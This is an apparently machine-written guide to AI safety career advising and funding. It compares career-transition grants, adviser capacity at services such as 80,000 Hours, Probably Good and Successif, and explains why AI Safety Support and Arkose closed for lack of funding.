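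Grantees can't hold a full-time or part-time job during the grant, and they send weekly progress updates. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the remaining money. BlueDot doesn't usually pay for a master's degree or a PhD, and it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia. The money is a fellowship grant, not a salary, so grantees have to work out their own tax.

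People who need less than $20,000 can apply for BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants, which cover useful work or exploration, including living costs. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that the first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, an average of about $650, and that most paid for computing power for small research projects. The limit has gone up since then, but someone asking for four months' rent should expect closer questioning than someone asking for $400 to repeat an experiment. *Rapid Grants* rules out party-political campaigning, which could affect someone moving into policy work.

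Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration, for people at any stage and in any country. That makes it a good first place to apply for someone in Delhi or someone who wants a master's degree. The form asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. The funder aims to decide within six weeks and may go faster if applicants explain why they need an earlier answer.

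Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down good applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant amount. In May 2026 it announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot but make the final decisions itself. Someone who applies to both organizations should therefore describe the same plan in each application and mention the other application.

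Bryce Cai, one of the past grant recipients Coefficient Giving describes, had co-founded a biology software company and planned to spend three to six months on introductory AI safety projects. During the grant, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, and he dropped his plan and ended up with a full-time job there. He is grateful for the grant but estimates that without it his move would have come several months later, so by his account it sped up his career change rather than causing it. Several months can still matter a lot to somebody paying rent. The funder chose this example, so, like the testimonials, it may not be typical.

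Older advice often recommends the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It no longer makes sense to plan around the fund, because EA Funds announced its closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund's lead wrote there that he and the other managers were stepping back because they had other work they thought more valuable, and because other funders now ran large programmes, including ones for career transitions. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects in the fund's field, and about $0.9 million to its replacement.

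The replacement is the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it is always open to applications and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and organisations starting something new. EA Funds launched it with about $1 million, which would pay for only 12 or 13 grants of $80,000, and is trying to raise more. EA Funds also warned that replies would be slow in the first few months. The fund's staff think the field has plenty of help for developing people and too little for starting organisations, so someone with a project has a better chance there than someone who wants time to study.

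Lightcone Commons, the platform through which the old fund is distributing most of its remaining money, also accepts applications from individuals. It expected to hand out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Coefficient Giving separately funds projects that build up the field, such as training or events. According to its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, most decisions take no more than three months, and individuals can apply, but a career move alone wouldn't qualify.

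| Funder | Best suited to | Amount | Decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | A full-time move with some work already done | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | No other job; rarely degrees; 23 excluded countries and territories |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Small projects and exploration | Up to $20,000 | Fast, no fixed time | Same excluded countries |
| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Degrees, internships, self-study; any country | No published range | Aims for six weeks | Other income may reduce the grant |
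| Transformative AI Fund | A new project by an individual or group | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | Slow at first | Small starting budget |
| Lightcone Commons | Projects, including individuals' | No published range | Rounds about every three months | The wait for the next round |
| 80,000 Hours' own grants | An advisee held up by a small cost | Not published | Not published | No public application |

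An applicant can reuse much of what she prepared for the call in a grant application to any funder. The milestones are usually the weakest part. "Learn about AI evaluations" is too vague for a funder to judge whether she has succeeded. A more useful milestone is "By the end of week six, publish a replication of one evaluation paper; if I can't reproduce its main result by week eight, switch to writing test questions for an existing team." The funder can check whether she has met it, and she knows when to change plans if she hasn't.

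### Following up

Advisers speak to 10 to 12 people a week and won't remember every promise, so the advisee should assume that staying in touch is up to her. Her routine might look like this:

- On the day of the call, email the adviser a list of what each of them agreed to do, with the paragraph for any introduction.
- Within a day of an introduction, reply and offer some times.
- After each conversation, send the adviser two sentences on what she learned and whether it changed her plan.
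- After two weeks, ask about anything the adviser promised that hasn't arrived.
- After a month, go through the list with a friend and drop or reschedule what she hasn't done.
- When she takes a job, moves or changes her mind about a field, tell the adviser and update her details for the headhunters.

A two-sentence note to the adviser is worth the trouble because advisers learn from these notes which experts are helpful, and it reminds the adviser of the advisee just as he is hearing about new jobs. In 2023 Hoskin wrote that people who had had a call were also invited to a Slack group where the team posted opportunities. Advisees can ask whether the group still exists.

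### Where this stage goes wrong

Some experts don't answer. They are usually volunteers with full-time jobs, so silence is weak evidence about what they thought of the advisee. She should send one reminder after a week, which could be a single line asking the easiest of her questions. If that fails, she can tell the adviser, who may know someone else and will want to know that this expert has stopped replying. She shouldn't put off a decision while she waits. If Ruth hasn't heard from the former fellow by 9 December, she still has the organisers' answer to her question about last year's participants and can decide without him.

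A worse mistake is to treat a place in the database as an application. An advisee agrees to let 80,000 Hours recommend her, feels she has made progress on finding a job, and stops looking. Nobody tells her when a search passes her over, so months can go by before she realises that nothing has come of it. At the record pace of spring 2026, hiring managers made about one contact per quarter for every eight people in the database, or one every two years for the average person. She should apply to every suitable job she finds, including those at organisations that use the headhunters. A message from a hiring manager is an invitation to apply, and she should answer it the same day.

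The most expensive mistake is to resign before funding is confirmed. People can take an encouraging call with an adviser or a good interview with a funder for a decision, but funders miss their own target dates and can change their plans for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Applicants waiting to hear from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 learned that it was closing. Its managers were still considering their applications and had passed many of them to Lightcone Commons, but anyone who had already left a job was now waiting on a new process.

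BlueDot requires grantees to have no other job, but an applicant can apply while still employed, tell the funder her notice period, and ask to start after it ends. She should resign only when she has a signed agreement and knows when the first payment will arrive. If she has to give three months' notice, she would start about three and a half months after applying, even if the decision takes only two weeks.

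Someone who asks for six months of living costs and plans to start job hunting in month six will probably run out of money. Marais had no confirmed paid contract after about six months of trying. Grant applicants should budget for the job search and start it by the third month, even though BlueDot will want any unspent money back if they find work early.

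## Who the advisers are and how many calls they can take

At the start of 2026, 80,000 Hours had four advisers. It received 9,444 applications for advising in 2024, and a team member once said a full-time load was about 400 calls a year. At that rate, talking to every applicant would have taken about 24 advisers. The smaller services are also short of advisers and have found different people to take the calls.

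### The team at 80,000 Hours

Few of the advisers came from careers work. 80,000 Hours had five advisers when it answered readers' questions in 2023. Hoskin has a PhD in psychology and neuroscience, and Porteous had studied philosophy and worked in management consulting. Matt Reardon is a lawyer, and Anemone Franz is a doctor who had worked on pandemic preparedness at a biotech start-up. Kasewa had been a research engineer. Lawsen, their former manager, used to be a teacher.

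Of those five, only Kasewa was among the four advisers 80,000 Hours profiled on its advising page in 2026. Laura González Salmerón, who now manages the team, spent three years as an equity analyst. Carrick Flynn has a law degree from Yale and has worked in public health, biosecurity and politics. Emily Dardaman researched risks from advanced AI at a consulting firm's think tank, then spent two years advising management consultants who wanted more useful work. Hers is the only one of these eight profiles that mentions earlier career advising. Advisees who stay in touch may not have the same adviser in three years, so the team needs good notes to pass on what each adviser has learned about a person.

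In its May 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours lists coaching experience as a plus and says it has hired strong advisers without any. It requires a strong understanding of effective altruism and of AI safety organisations. Candidates must also know at least one field, such as AI policy or biosecurity, well enough for a specialist to take them seriously, and must have run something without being told how. By the end of their first year, advisers should have well-developed views on two or three narrower topics. The team doesn't expect anyone to be strong at everything, because it hires people whose strengths complement each other.

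Someone 20 years into a career may doubt that an adviser with much less experience can help her. 80,000 Hours warns candidates for its adviser jobs that they will often advise "people who know their field better than you do". But an adviser talks to many employers and has watched hundreds of other people consider similar moves. That helps if she wants to know which AI safety organisations need a finance director. It helps less if she wants to know what it's like to work for someone 15 years younger, because an adviser doesn't learn that from taking calls.

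Recent hiring partly addresses the concern. Flynn has worked on four continents, Jack Rafferty has founded a charity, and the 2026 advert seeks people with a record in research, policy, operations, entrepreneurship or grantmaking. But a team of five can't cover every profession, and a police officer or head nurse will probably not find an adviser who has done their job. They can choose the adviser with the closest background and use the call to ask about AI safety, which the adviser knows better than they do.

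Pay has risen as well. 80,000 Hours' *Advisor [Applications closed]* (2024) gave a starting salary of more than £66,000 for someone with five years of highly relevant experience. The 2026 range is £105,000 to £125,000 in London, $150,000 to $180,000 in Washington and $170,000 to $205,000 in San Francisco. The 2024 figure is a minimum for one level of experience, so it isn't strictly comparable with the London range, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the team now wants more senior people or has to pay more to get them. Advisers also earn more than the organisation's headhunters, whose London range De Santis gave as £84,000 to £109,000 that August.

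Candidates for adviser jobs at 80,000 Hours have interviews, then a work test, a live advising session with a current adviser, or both. The last stage is an assessment over several days, preferably in person. 80,000 Hours pays candidates for the work test and the long assessment if they have the right to work where they do them. The live session is probably the most informative part, since a candidate can know a lot about AI policy and still spend 20 of the 30 minutes talking instead of listening.

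Each hire takes a lot of effort. In the last quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours put three candidates through the multi-day assessment, more than it had planned. It had signed one of them by the time it reported on the quarter.

### Ten to twelve calls a week, or six

New advisers at 80,000 Hours should expect 10 to 12 calls a week. If all four advisers had kept up that pace through the 13 weeks of the first quarter of 2026, they would have held 520 to 624 calls. Their target was roughly 300, or about six a week each.

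Each advisee takes an estimated two and a quarter hours of an adviser's time, as of 2023, which is much longer than the call itself. At that rate, ten calls a week take 22 and a half hours and 12 take 27. In the remaining time, advisers have to keep up with AI and with who is hiring, and help with marketing, evaluation and record-keeping. 80,000 Hours advisers said people were often surprised that they didn't take five calls a day, which would take more than 11 hours by the same estimate.

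Holidays explain less than a third of the gap. Advisers get 25 days of leave plus public holidays, which in England leaves about 45 working weeks. An adviser who took 10 to 12 calls in each of those weeks would take 450 to 540 a year, or about nine or ten per calendar week.

The rest is harder to divide up. The 2026 advert describes what a new adviser should be doing by the end of the first year, which may be more than the current team manages. Advisers can also take charge of a second area of work: deciding whom the team talks to and how to reach them, measuring whether advising works, giving small grants, or trying new formats. They spend time on hiring too, since they run the live tests and help newcomers settle in. The higher bar for applicants may have left some slots empty, and preparing to advise a senior official probably takes longer than preparing to advise a student. The team may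 have set the target of 300 low enough to be sure of meeting it. All four advisers had met their targets the quarter before.

A similar service should plan for six calls a week per adviser. Three new advisers would then add about 900 calls a year, compared with the 1,350 to 1,620 that the advertised pace implies. If they work faster, the service can accept more applicants, which is much easier than cancelling promised calls.

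### Why the team grows slowly

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours named staffing as the main limit on the growth of advising. A member of its website team had already listed a shortage of great advisers among the organisation's bottlenecks in 2023.

Money alone probably wouldn't fix the shortage of advisers. A staff member once explained that good advisers need a broad and deep understanding of effective altruism as well as skill with people, and that most people with both have several other excellent options. Many of those options are the jobs that advisers recommend to advisees. Hiring a policy specialist as an adviser, for example, does good overall only if her calls achieve more than her policy work would have. Training a new adviser also takes experienced staff away from their own calls, which reduces capacity before increasing it.

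80,000 Hours responded by raising its bar for applicants, hiring a specialist to build tools such as its AI adviser, and trying harder to recruit advisers. In May 2026 it was looking for up to three more, and offered £750 or $1,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate it didn't already know about. Its advising page now offers a choice of five advisers, one more than the team had at the start of the year.

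Tools that shorten the work around each call could help more than another round of hiring. If AI transcripts and AI-drafted emails cut the time per advisee from two and a quarter hours to one and three-quarters, an adviser who holds 300 calls a year could hold about 385 in the same number of hours. Four advisers would together gain about 340 calls, slightly more than a fifth adviser would add at the current pace. The half-hour saving is hypothetical, since 80,000 Hours hasn't published a new estimate of the time each advisee takes.

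### Probably Good starts again

Vaishnav Sunil was the adviser in charge of Probably Good's first advising programme when it launched in 2023. He had an MBA and belonged to an MIT group working to reduce catastrophic biological risks. The organisation expected to accept a wide range of people at first, find out whom it could help most, and decide later whether to specialise.

Probably Good later stopped its one-on-one advising programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, it thanked 80,000 Hours for advice that had been "instrumental" in shaping the new version. It hired two advisers and set up a sturdier system for them to work in, and by May 2026 it had passed 500 calls. One of the two is probably Tom Rowlands, its senior adviser, who lives in São Paulo, has between 6 and 15 years' work experience and has received career coaching from 80,000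 Hours.

The relaunch came in 2025, so the 500 calls took 16 months at most. Each adviser therefore took at least three or four a week, and probably more, since one or both may have started well after the relaunch. Over the same period, the advisers also did Probably Good's headhunting and ran 18 workshops for more than 380 people. With about 21 participants each, workshops reach many more people per hour of an adviser's time, but the adviser can't learn much about any one of them. Probably Good has since paused both the workshops and the headhunting, and is simplifying its advising process so that the same advisers can take more calls.

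The service fixed its process while it had few advisers, then hired, and dropped the extra work once it saw that two people couldn't do everything well. This order is useful to other small services. The service's main vulnerability is its size, because if one of its two advisers leaves, it loses half its capacity until a replacement is ready.

### Successif's longer cases

Moneer, the Successif adviser who answered the tired software engineer, had been a school principal for ten years. He moved into AI safety after a year-long career break, during which he logged about 170 things he tried, such as applications, conversations and volunteer projects. He recently made the same kind of change as the people he advises. An adviser like him may know less about a particular policy debate than an 80,000 Hours adviser, but he has a better idea of what it is like to go four months without an offer.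 He may also rely too much on the methods that worked for him.

Successif had held 400 or more sessions by July 2025. If the count goes back to its start in 2022, the whole service averaged between two and three sessions a week. The count leaves out mock interviews, comments on applications and emails between sessions, which take up much of the time in this kind of support. The current pace is probably higher, because the staff member who described Successif's expansion was writing after it had added capacity.

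A service that holds several sessions with each person has to track how many people each adviser is helping at once. An adviser who holds six sessions a week and sees each person every three weeks has 18 current advisees. If each stays for six months, he can take on only 36 new people a year, while an adviser who holds six single calls a week can see about 300. Each person who stays an extra three months takes a place from someone waiting, so the adviser needs a rule for when to end the advising, even if it's only a review after the fourth session.

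Successif saves its advisers time by giving some routine work to others. It offered its application scorer $30 an hour, or about $3,100 to $4,700 a year for two to three hours a week. An adviser who did the scoring would lose at least one session a week. Successif has also matched its intake to what its staff know, and its *Join our AI program* gave this as one reason for its focus on AI.

### Paid specialists and volunteers

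Volunteers at AI Safety Quest commit to at least three hours a week for six months and hold one to four half-hour calls a week. The organization looks for good listeners who can handle scheduling and basic records, rather than for experts, and prefers people who have been through a difficult career change. In autumn 2025 it hoped to recruit two more volunteers.

One volunteer therefore holds between 26 and 104 calls in six months. Volunteers leave after six months unless persuaded to stay, so a service would need to recruit and train between 4 and 16 of them every year to match a paid adviser's 400 calls.

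| Who takes the calls | Calls per person in a year | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours adviser, as advertised | 450–540 | 10–12 a week for 45 weeks |
| 80,000 Hours adviser, 2023 estimate | About 400 | The team's own figure |
| 80,000 Hours adviser, early 2026 | About 300 | Quarterly target, scaled up |
| Probably Good adviser | At least 190 | 500 calls, two advisers, 16 months at most |
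| AI Safety Quest volunteer | 52–208 | 1–4 a week, if the volunteer stays a full year |

The clearest advantage of paid staff is knowledge, because they spend part of every week reading and talking to employers, which a volunteer with three hours a week can't do. That knowledge matters a great deal to an engineer choosing between two employers but little to a beginner choosing an introductory course. Paid staff also have better contacts. A hiring manager will read an email from an adviser who has sent her good people before, and a new volunteer has no such record.

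Experienced people could volunteer too. The commenter who criticised 80,000 Hours in about 2021 proposed that two to four paid staff manage a large group of experienced volunteers, and guessed that a hundred people would gladly give a couple of hours a month. That would be 2,400 hours a year, enough for nearly 1,100 advisees at two and a quarter hours each, which is not far below the number of calls 80,000 Hours held in 2024. These volunteers would know their own fields better than a general adviser would.

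But each expert would see only about 11 people a year, so it would take decades to get the experience a paid adviser gets in one year. An advisee's options would also depend heavily on which expert she got. A biosecurity researcher may be very good at describing biosecurity research but a poor judge of whether a particular advisee should do it. 80,000 Hours avoids this problem by introducing people to experts only after a call with an adviser.

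Volunteers also take up staff time. If recruiting, training and supervising one took 15 hours, each call would use between 9 and 35 minutes of staff time, depending on how many calls the volunteer held. A paid adviser spends far more time than that on each advisee, so volunteers are worth using for calls that need general knowledge and a friendly listener. A service that can fund one salary could reasonably hire someone to train volunteers and take the few calls that are too hard for them.

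### Checking the calls and noticing overload

The best-documented checks are at 80,000 Hours. Lawsen estimated in 2023 that he had given detailed feedback on more than 100 calls, most of them in the previous year. The team held about 1,500 calls a year, so Lawsen, its most active reviewer, reviewed at most one in ten. He thought harmful advice was extremely rare in the calls he heard about, and that colleagues would raise even small concerns. One colleague told him that his tone on a call might have come across as "teacher-y", and another thought an advisee might have felt intimidated at the start. He also worked with effective altruism's community health staff, who handle reports of bad conduct, and in some cases the team stopped introducing advisees to a particular person.

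Reviewing calls this way is good at catching poor tone, false statements and overconfidence. It's much worse at catching advice that sounds sensible but turns out badly a year later, because the reviewer knows no more than the adviser about what happened after the call. Transcripts make it easier to check a random sample of calls, which would be better than letting advisers choose which ones to share. Longer advising relationships offer a different check, since a Successif adviser who gives bad advice may hear about it a month later.

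Volunteer services need call reviews most and have the least staff time for them. A trainer could listen to each volunteer's first three calls and then one a month, with the advisee's permission. If a volunteer holds two half-hour calls a week, the trainer would listen to eight of 52 calls over six months, which takes four hours.

An overloaded adviser usually neglects the work around the calls first, because people notice a missed call. She reads the preparation document five minutes beforehand, or sends the follow-up email a week late and forgets one of the introductions. Advisees may assume this is normal for a busy person and say nothing. A manager can catch the problem by tracking how long follow-up emails take and how many promised introductions are still unsent after two weeks.

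Past advisees also add to the load. Hoskin had spoken to more than 200 people in her first year and invited all of them to write to her when new decisions came up, and she said she spent a lot of time on email. An adviser who holds 400 calls a year has 1,200 former advisees after three years. If one in ten writes each year and each reply takes half an hour, the replies take 60 hours a year, about as long as advising 27 new people.

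Outsiders can judge the advisers' capacity most easily by waiting times. Around 2021, before a larger team shared the work, some applicants to 80,000 Hours waited more than a month for a decision. The head of the team at the time called turning people away the worst part of her job. The promised wait recently rose from about two weeks to as many as three, which could be an early sign of strain or just more caution. 80,000 Hours gives each member of staff £5,000 a year towards mental health support, and it tells candidates for the adviser job that they should find 10 to 12 serious conversations a week energising. Someone who finds six a week draining will probably do better work in another job, even if she knows a lot about AI.

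## Who pays, and why two services closed

Calls are free for advisees at all four main services. AI Safety Quest keeps its costs low by relying on volunteers. The other three depend on philanthropic funders, and Coefficient Giving is the largest known donor to each. Such a service can lose nearly all its income if one or two funders turn it down or take too long to answer. In 2023, AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for an answer, and in 2025, Arkose closed after a year of failed funding applications.

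### The funders

Donors had given 80,000 Hours about £45 million by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. More than £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, which gave in every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. Even if every other donor listed separately gave the most its bracket allows, their total would be less than £11 million. Some of the rest came from groups of anonymous donors and people who gave under £25,000, but Coefficient Giving probably gave well over £20 million.

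80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024, more than three times as much as in 2020. That paid for much more than advising, including a podcast, a website and a job board. In mid-2025 the organisation wasn't trying to raise money.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave Successif two grants totalling $778,570, starting in February 2023. In 2024 it added $1,149,000 over two years. It also gave Probably Good about $3 million in four grants: $300,000 for general support, $455,800 in 2023, $250,000 in May 2024 and $2 million that September. The last was meant to cover two years, according to Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* (2024). (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funders.) The $2 million is presumably the grant that Probably Good credits for its growth. The $250,000 may have kept the organisation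 going while the funder considered the larger sum.

Both two-year grants were due to run out in 2026, so Successif and Probably Good each had to persuade the same funder again that year or find another.

Smaller services draw on other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $72,000 for Impact Academy. The fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks several outside evaluators to put a value on each application, and favours grants that at least one of them is excited about over grants that all of them mildly like.

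In 2026 Coefficient Giving put out a call for more organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. It had planned to award about $5 million but awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations. Its other funds expected to support up to 16 more, which would bring the total to about one applicant in 11. The call covered global health, farmed animals and climate as well as catastrophic risks, so a service that advises only on AI safety was competing for part of the total.

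Coefficient Giving judged advising programmes by how many career changes they could bring about for their budget. Advising programmes were the most common kind of grantee, but most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements, partly because fellowships cost more per person. A fellowship also ends with a piece of work that a funder can look at.

### AI Safety Support

Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn built AI Safety Support during 2020, and by June both were spending most of their working time on it. Newcomers could book a call with either of them. Linsefors said the founders didn't have all the answers but could probably give people a better map of the field. Twice a month they held an online discussion day, with a talk followed by small groups, at times that suited people on different continents. They also tried a mentoring scheme in which a third-year PhD student counted as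 experienced enough to mentor.

AI Safety Support kept adding services. In December 2021, according to the EA Forum, it began offering free health coaching to anyone working on AI safety, and in January 2023 it launched a site listing training programmes. It also sent out a newsletter, helped to run a Slack group for alignment researchers, kept a long page of links and offered fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives grants for a project that isn't one and does its accounts. One user thanked Hepburn for four of these services and suspected they had used others without knowing who ran them.

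The founders relied on donations because the people they helped were mostly students with little or no income. Funding was already uncertain when Linsefors announced the organisation in November 2020, because a fairly large donation had been delayed for an unknown time. EA Forum lists $425,000 in grants up to July 2022, of which the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund each gave $200,000 and EA Funds gave $25,000. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

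On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced AI Safety Support's pause, which had in practice begun some time before. He wrote that a lack of funding was only part of the reason and that he wasn't looking for offers. When readers asked, he explained that the organisation had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and had run out of money while waiting for a decision. He was also burnt out, and even with full funding, he wouldn't have wanted to be running it the next time it needed money.

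A few weeks before announcing the pause, Hepburn had talked to a potential donor who could personally have paid for another year. The donor hesitated mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't decided whether to fund AI Safety Support. They assumed the fund had plenty of money, and took its silence to mean that it had concerns about the organisation. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed because it was short of money. If he had known earlier, he could have told the donor, which might have helped both organisations. He thought better communication would help applicants more than faster decisions, and would be easier to achieve.

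Hepburn also reasoned that the fund would already have rejected him if his application had been below its normal standard. That is plausible, but a fund short of money may also leave borderline applications until last. EA Funds said in August 2023 that donations had been falling for a year, so the managers probably knew about the shortage while Hepburn was waiting. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had reported payments of $12.16 million over 16 months, or about $760,000 a month, in *April 2023*. By September the fund was $450,000 a month short for the next six months, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

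A month after AI Safety Support announced its pause, Linch and calebp (2023) publicly asked for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. By 13 September, about six weeks after the pause was announced, the fund had about $3.3 million more, including matching money from Open Philanthropy, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months.

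One commenter said that, as far as they knew, the closure was entirely about money, and added that people who don't get paid "tend to quit and move on". Hepburn knows his own decision better, and he gave both reasons. The commenter's second remark still helps explain why a late grant wouldn't have restarted the work, since the person who did it had made other plans by then.

The legal charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, carried on because it also sponsored other people's projects. Just before the pause, Open Philanthropy gave it $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort of the MATS fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave another $732,631 for MATS that November and $2,381,609 in May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). Together these grants are about ten times the known total for the organisation's own work. Because the money was for MATS, Hepburn couldn't have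 spent it on coaching, but a donor who glanced at the accounts might have thought the charity was rich. In June 2026 the charity was still on the Australian register with revenue of $5.7 million, according to CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*.

Hepburn's next project, Ashgro, also sponsors AI safety projects and handles their accounting, grants and staff administration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists eight grants that were to go wholly or partly through Ashgro. Sponsors usually keep a small percentage of each grant they handle, so their income rises with their workload. A free coaching service takes on more costs with each call but no more income, which may be why the sponsorship work outlasted the coaching.

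### Arkose

Arkose tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into technical AI safety research. Its founder, Vael Gates, started with two operations staff and later handed leadership to Victoria. Arkose found people mainly by emailing 200 to 500 researchers from a database each week and inviting them to book a call. The overall response rate was 2.3%, or 5 to 12 responses a week. At least 179 of the calls came from emails to people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences.

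Arkose spoke to 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. On a typical 37-minute call, the adviser introduced the catastrophic risks from AI and discussed which research directions matched the person's expertise. The adviser then went through specific openings, such as jobs, grants and training, and commented on any plans the person already had.

Arkose rarely spoke to anyone twice, but it offered other help. It kept a list of 41 AI safety experts and introduced people to them when their research interests clearly matched. After the call, 114 people chose to set goals and have Arkose check on their progress. Arkose also published lists of papers and opportunities, and a database of researchers interested in AI safety that showed which were looking for PhD students or postdocs.

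Arkose closed because it couldn't raise more money. Over its last year it applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones. Funders gave it very little feedback, and often none. With little money left, the team chose to stop rather than redesign the service to suit funders whose objections it could only guess at. Most advisees who gave feedback had said the call sped up their involvement in AI safety, but that evidence wasn't enough to win a grant.

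### What each call cost

Arkose is the easiest service to cost, because calls were its main activity and its main grant is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommended $683,000 for it. Dividing that by 311 people gives about $2,200 each, if four assumptions hold:

- The fund paid the full amount it had recommended.
- Arkose had no other income. When asked where its money came from, Arkose named only this fund.
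- It had spent everything by June 2025.
- All the spending counts as the cost of calls, including the public lists and the database.

The total is consistent with the cost of a team of three. Gates advertised a call specialist's job at $75,000 to $95,000. Three people earning $85,000 a year would cost $510,000 over two years, before payroll taxes, software and other expenses.

If a third of the money went on the public resources, a call cost about $1,500. If Arkose had another $200,000 that it didn't mention, a call cost about $2,800. The calls totalled about 190 hours, so on the central estimate an hour of conversation cost about $3,600. Most of the staff's time must have gone on finding people, preparing and following up. Arkose averaged just under four calls a week, while a single adviser at 80,000 Hours holds about six.

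A similar estimate for 80,000 Hours needs more guesswork. Excluding about $3 million of marketing, its 2024 costs were about $7.4 million, or $200,000 for each of its 37 staff. If six of them worked on advising, a guess based on the five advisers and one manager it had in 2023, the 1,317 calls that year cost about $900 each. But the adverts helped to bring in applicants, and including a third of the marketing budget would raise the cost to about $1,700 per call. That is closer to Arkose's $2,200, which already includes the cost of finding people.

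A funder would also compare calls with other uses of the same money. BlueDot's average Career Transition Grant, about $63,000, costs as much as 29 Arkose calls. Which is better value depends on whether the calls caused at least one of those 29 people to make a change as large as a full-time move into the field.

### Why funders may have said no

Arkose guessed that its audience worried funders. A clumsy email or call could put a senior researcher off AI safety, and emailing up to 500 people a week creates many chances for that. A bad call wastes half an hour of a student's time, but it may lead a professor to discourage her whole laboratory.

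Funders may also have doubted the evidence. A survey filled in right after a call can't show what people went on to do. Arkose sent people a form six months later, but it was cautious about their privacy and found it hard to share specific successes in public. Funders may have seen more evidence in private and still found too few clear cases.

Competition probably also mattered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $639,000 for MATS Research in 2024. Arkose wasn't on its list that year, for the second half of 2023, or for 2025. This proves little, because the lists leave out some grants and don't show who applied, and Arkose had closed by mid-2025. But if Arkose applied in 2024, none of the evaluators was excited enough about it. Funders could also have expected 80,000 Hours to reach the same people, since it had started inviting promising candidates to calls by mid-2025.

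The best argument against these reasons is the shortage of supervisors that MATS Research described, because Arkose was recruiting professors while many other programmes were adding to the number of juniors waiting for supervision. One commenter on the closing post thought that no other organisation was filling this niche and that Arkose seemed to be doing a good job. Funders have good reasons not to explain every refusal, but without an explanation, people planning a similar service can't tell whether to change the idea, the team or the price.

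| | AI Safety Support | Arkose |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Students, early-career and independent researchers | Experienced machine learning professionals |
| Known grants | $425,000 from three funders | $683,000 from one funder |
| Funders' last answer | None before the money ran out | Refusals, mostly without reasons |
| Leader at the end | A founder who was burnt out | The founder's successor |
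| What continued | Sponsorship of other projects; the Slack group | The public lists, with fewer updates |

A new leader would have dealt with Hepburn's exhaustion, but Arkose changed leaders and still closed. Both organisations found money to start but failed when they needed more. By then, donors expected evidence that is hard for a young service to produce.

### Starting or funding the next one

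Someone starting an advising service now has better prospects of a first grant than Hepburn had of a renewal in 2023. More funders are active, and EA Funds says that others want to give away billions of dollars from AI company employees. The new Transformative AI Fund will pay for field-building, including career services, and EA Funds wants it to be quick and tolerant of failure. But it will mostly fund projects in their early stages, so founders should ask at the outset what would justify a second grant and collect that evidence from the first advising call. Advisees could also say on the application form whether the service may describe their cases to funders.

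Founders should also plan when they would make a second application if the first is rejected. Suppose a service spends $30,000 a month and has $180,000 on 1 January, enough to last until the end of June. It applies to a funder that takes three months to decide and is rejected at the end of March. It then applies to another funder that takes just as long, and the second answer arrives as the money runs out. With $270,000, the service would still have three months of money after the second answer, which it could use to plan the next year's work or to finish with its advisees and close properly. It is therefore sensible to start applying with nine months of money left, and the founders should agree in advance when they will stop accepting new people.

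More funders help only if they decide independently. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 37% of applications in its generous period. A service that applied to three independent funders with that approval rate would still have a one-in-four chance of being refused by all three. Hepburn's donor was not independent, because they were waiting for the fund. Services would benefit from asking each donor early whether they would give if another refused.

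Funders can encourage organisations to find more donors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected its next grant to 80,000 Hours to be the smallest of three sums, one of which was the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors that year. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which it pays only if the organisation raises outside donations. Of the $200,000 it recommended for the training programme AI Safety Camp, $110,000 was a matching pledge. Such pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, but a service with no other donors could end up with less than half of the announced total.

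Lightcone Commons, which took over most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, may prevent the kind of stand-off Hepburn described. According to EA Funds, funders there who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away, so none has to wait and see what the others do. But funders who choose the same evaluators will make the same mistakes, so a service that does badly there should still apply to funders outside it.

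An applicant who has waited too long can ask a question that is easier to answer than "Have you decided?" For example:

> We have money until 30 June. Could you tell us by 15 April whether the delay is due to your finances or to doubts about our work? If it's your finances, may we tell another donor who is waiting for your decision?

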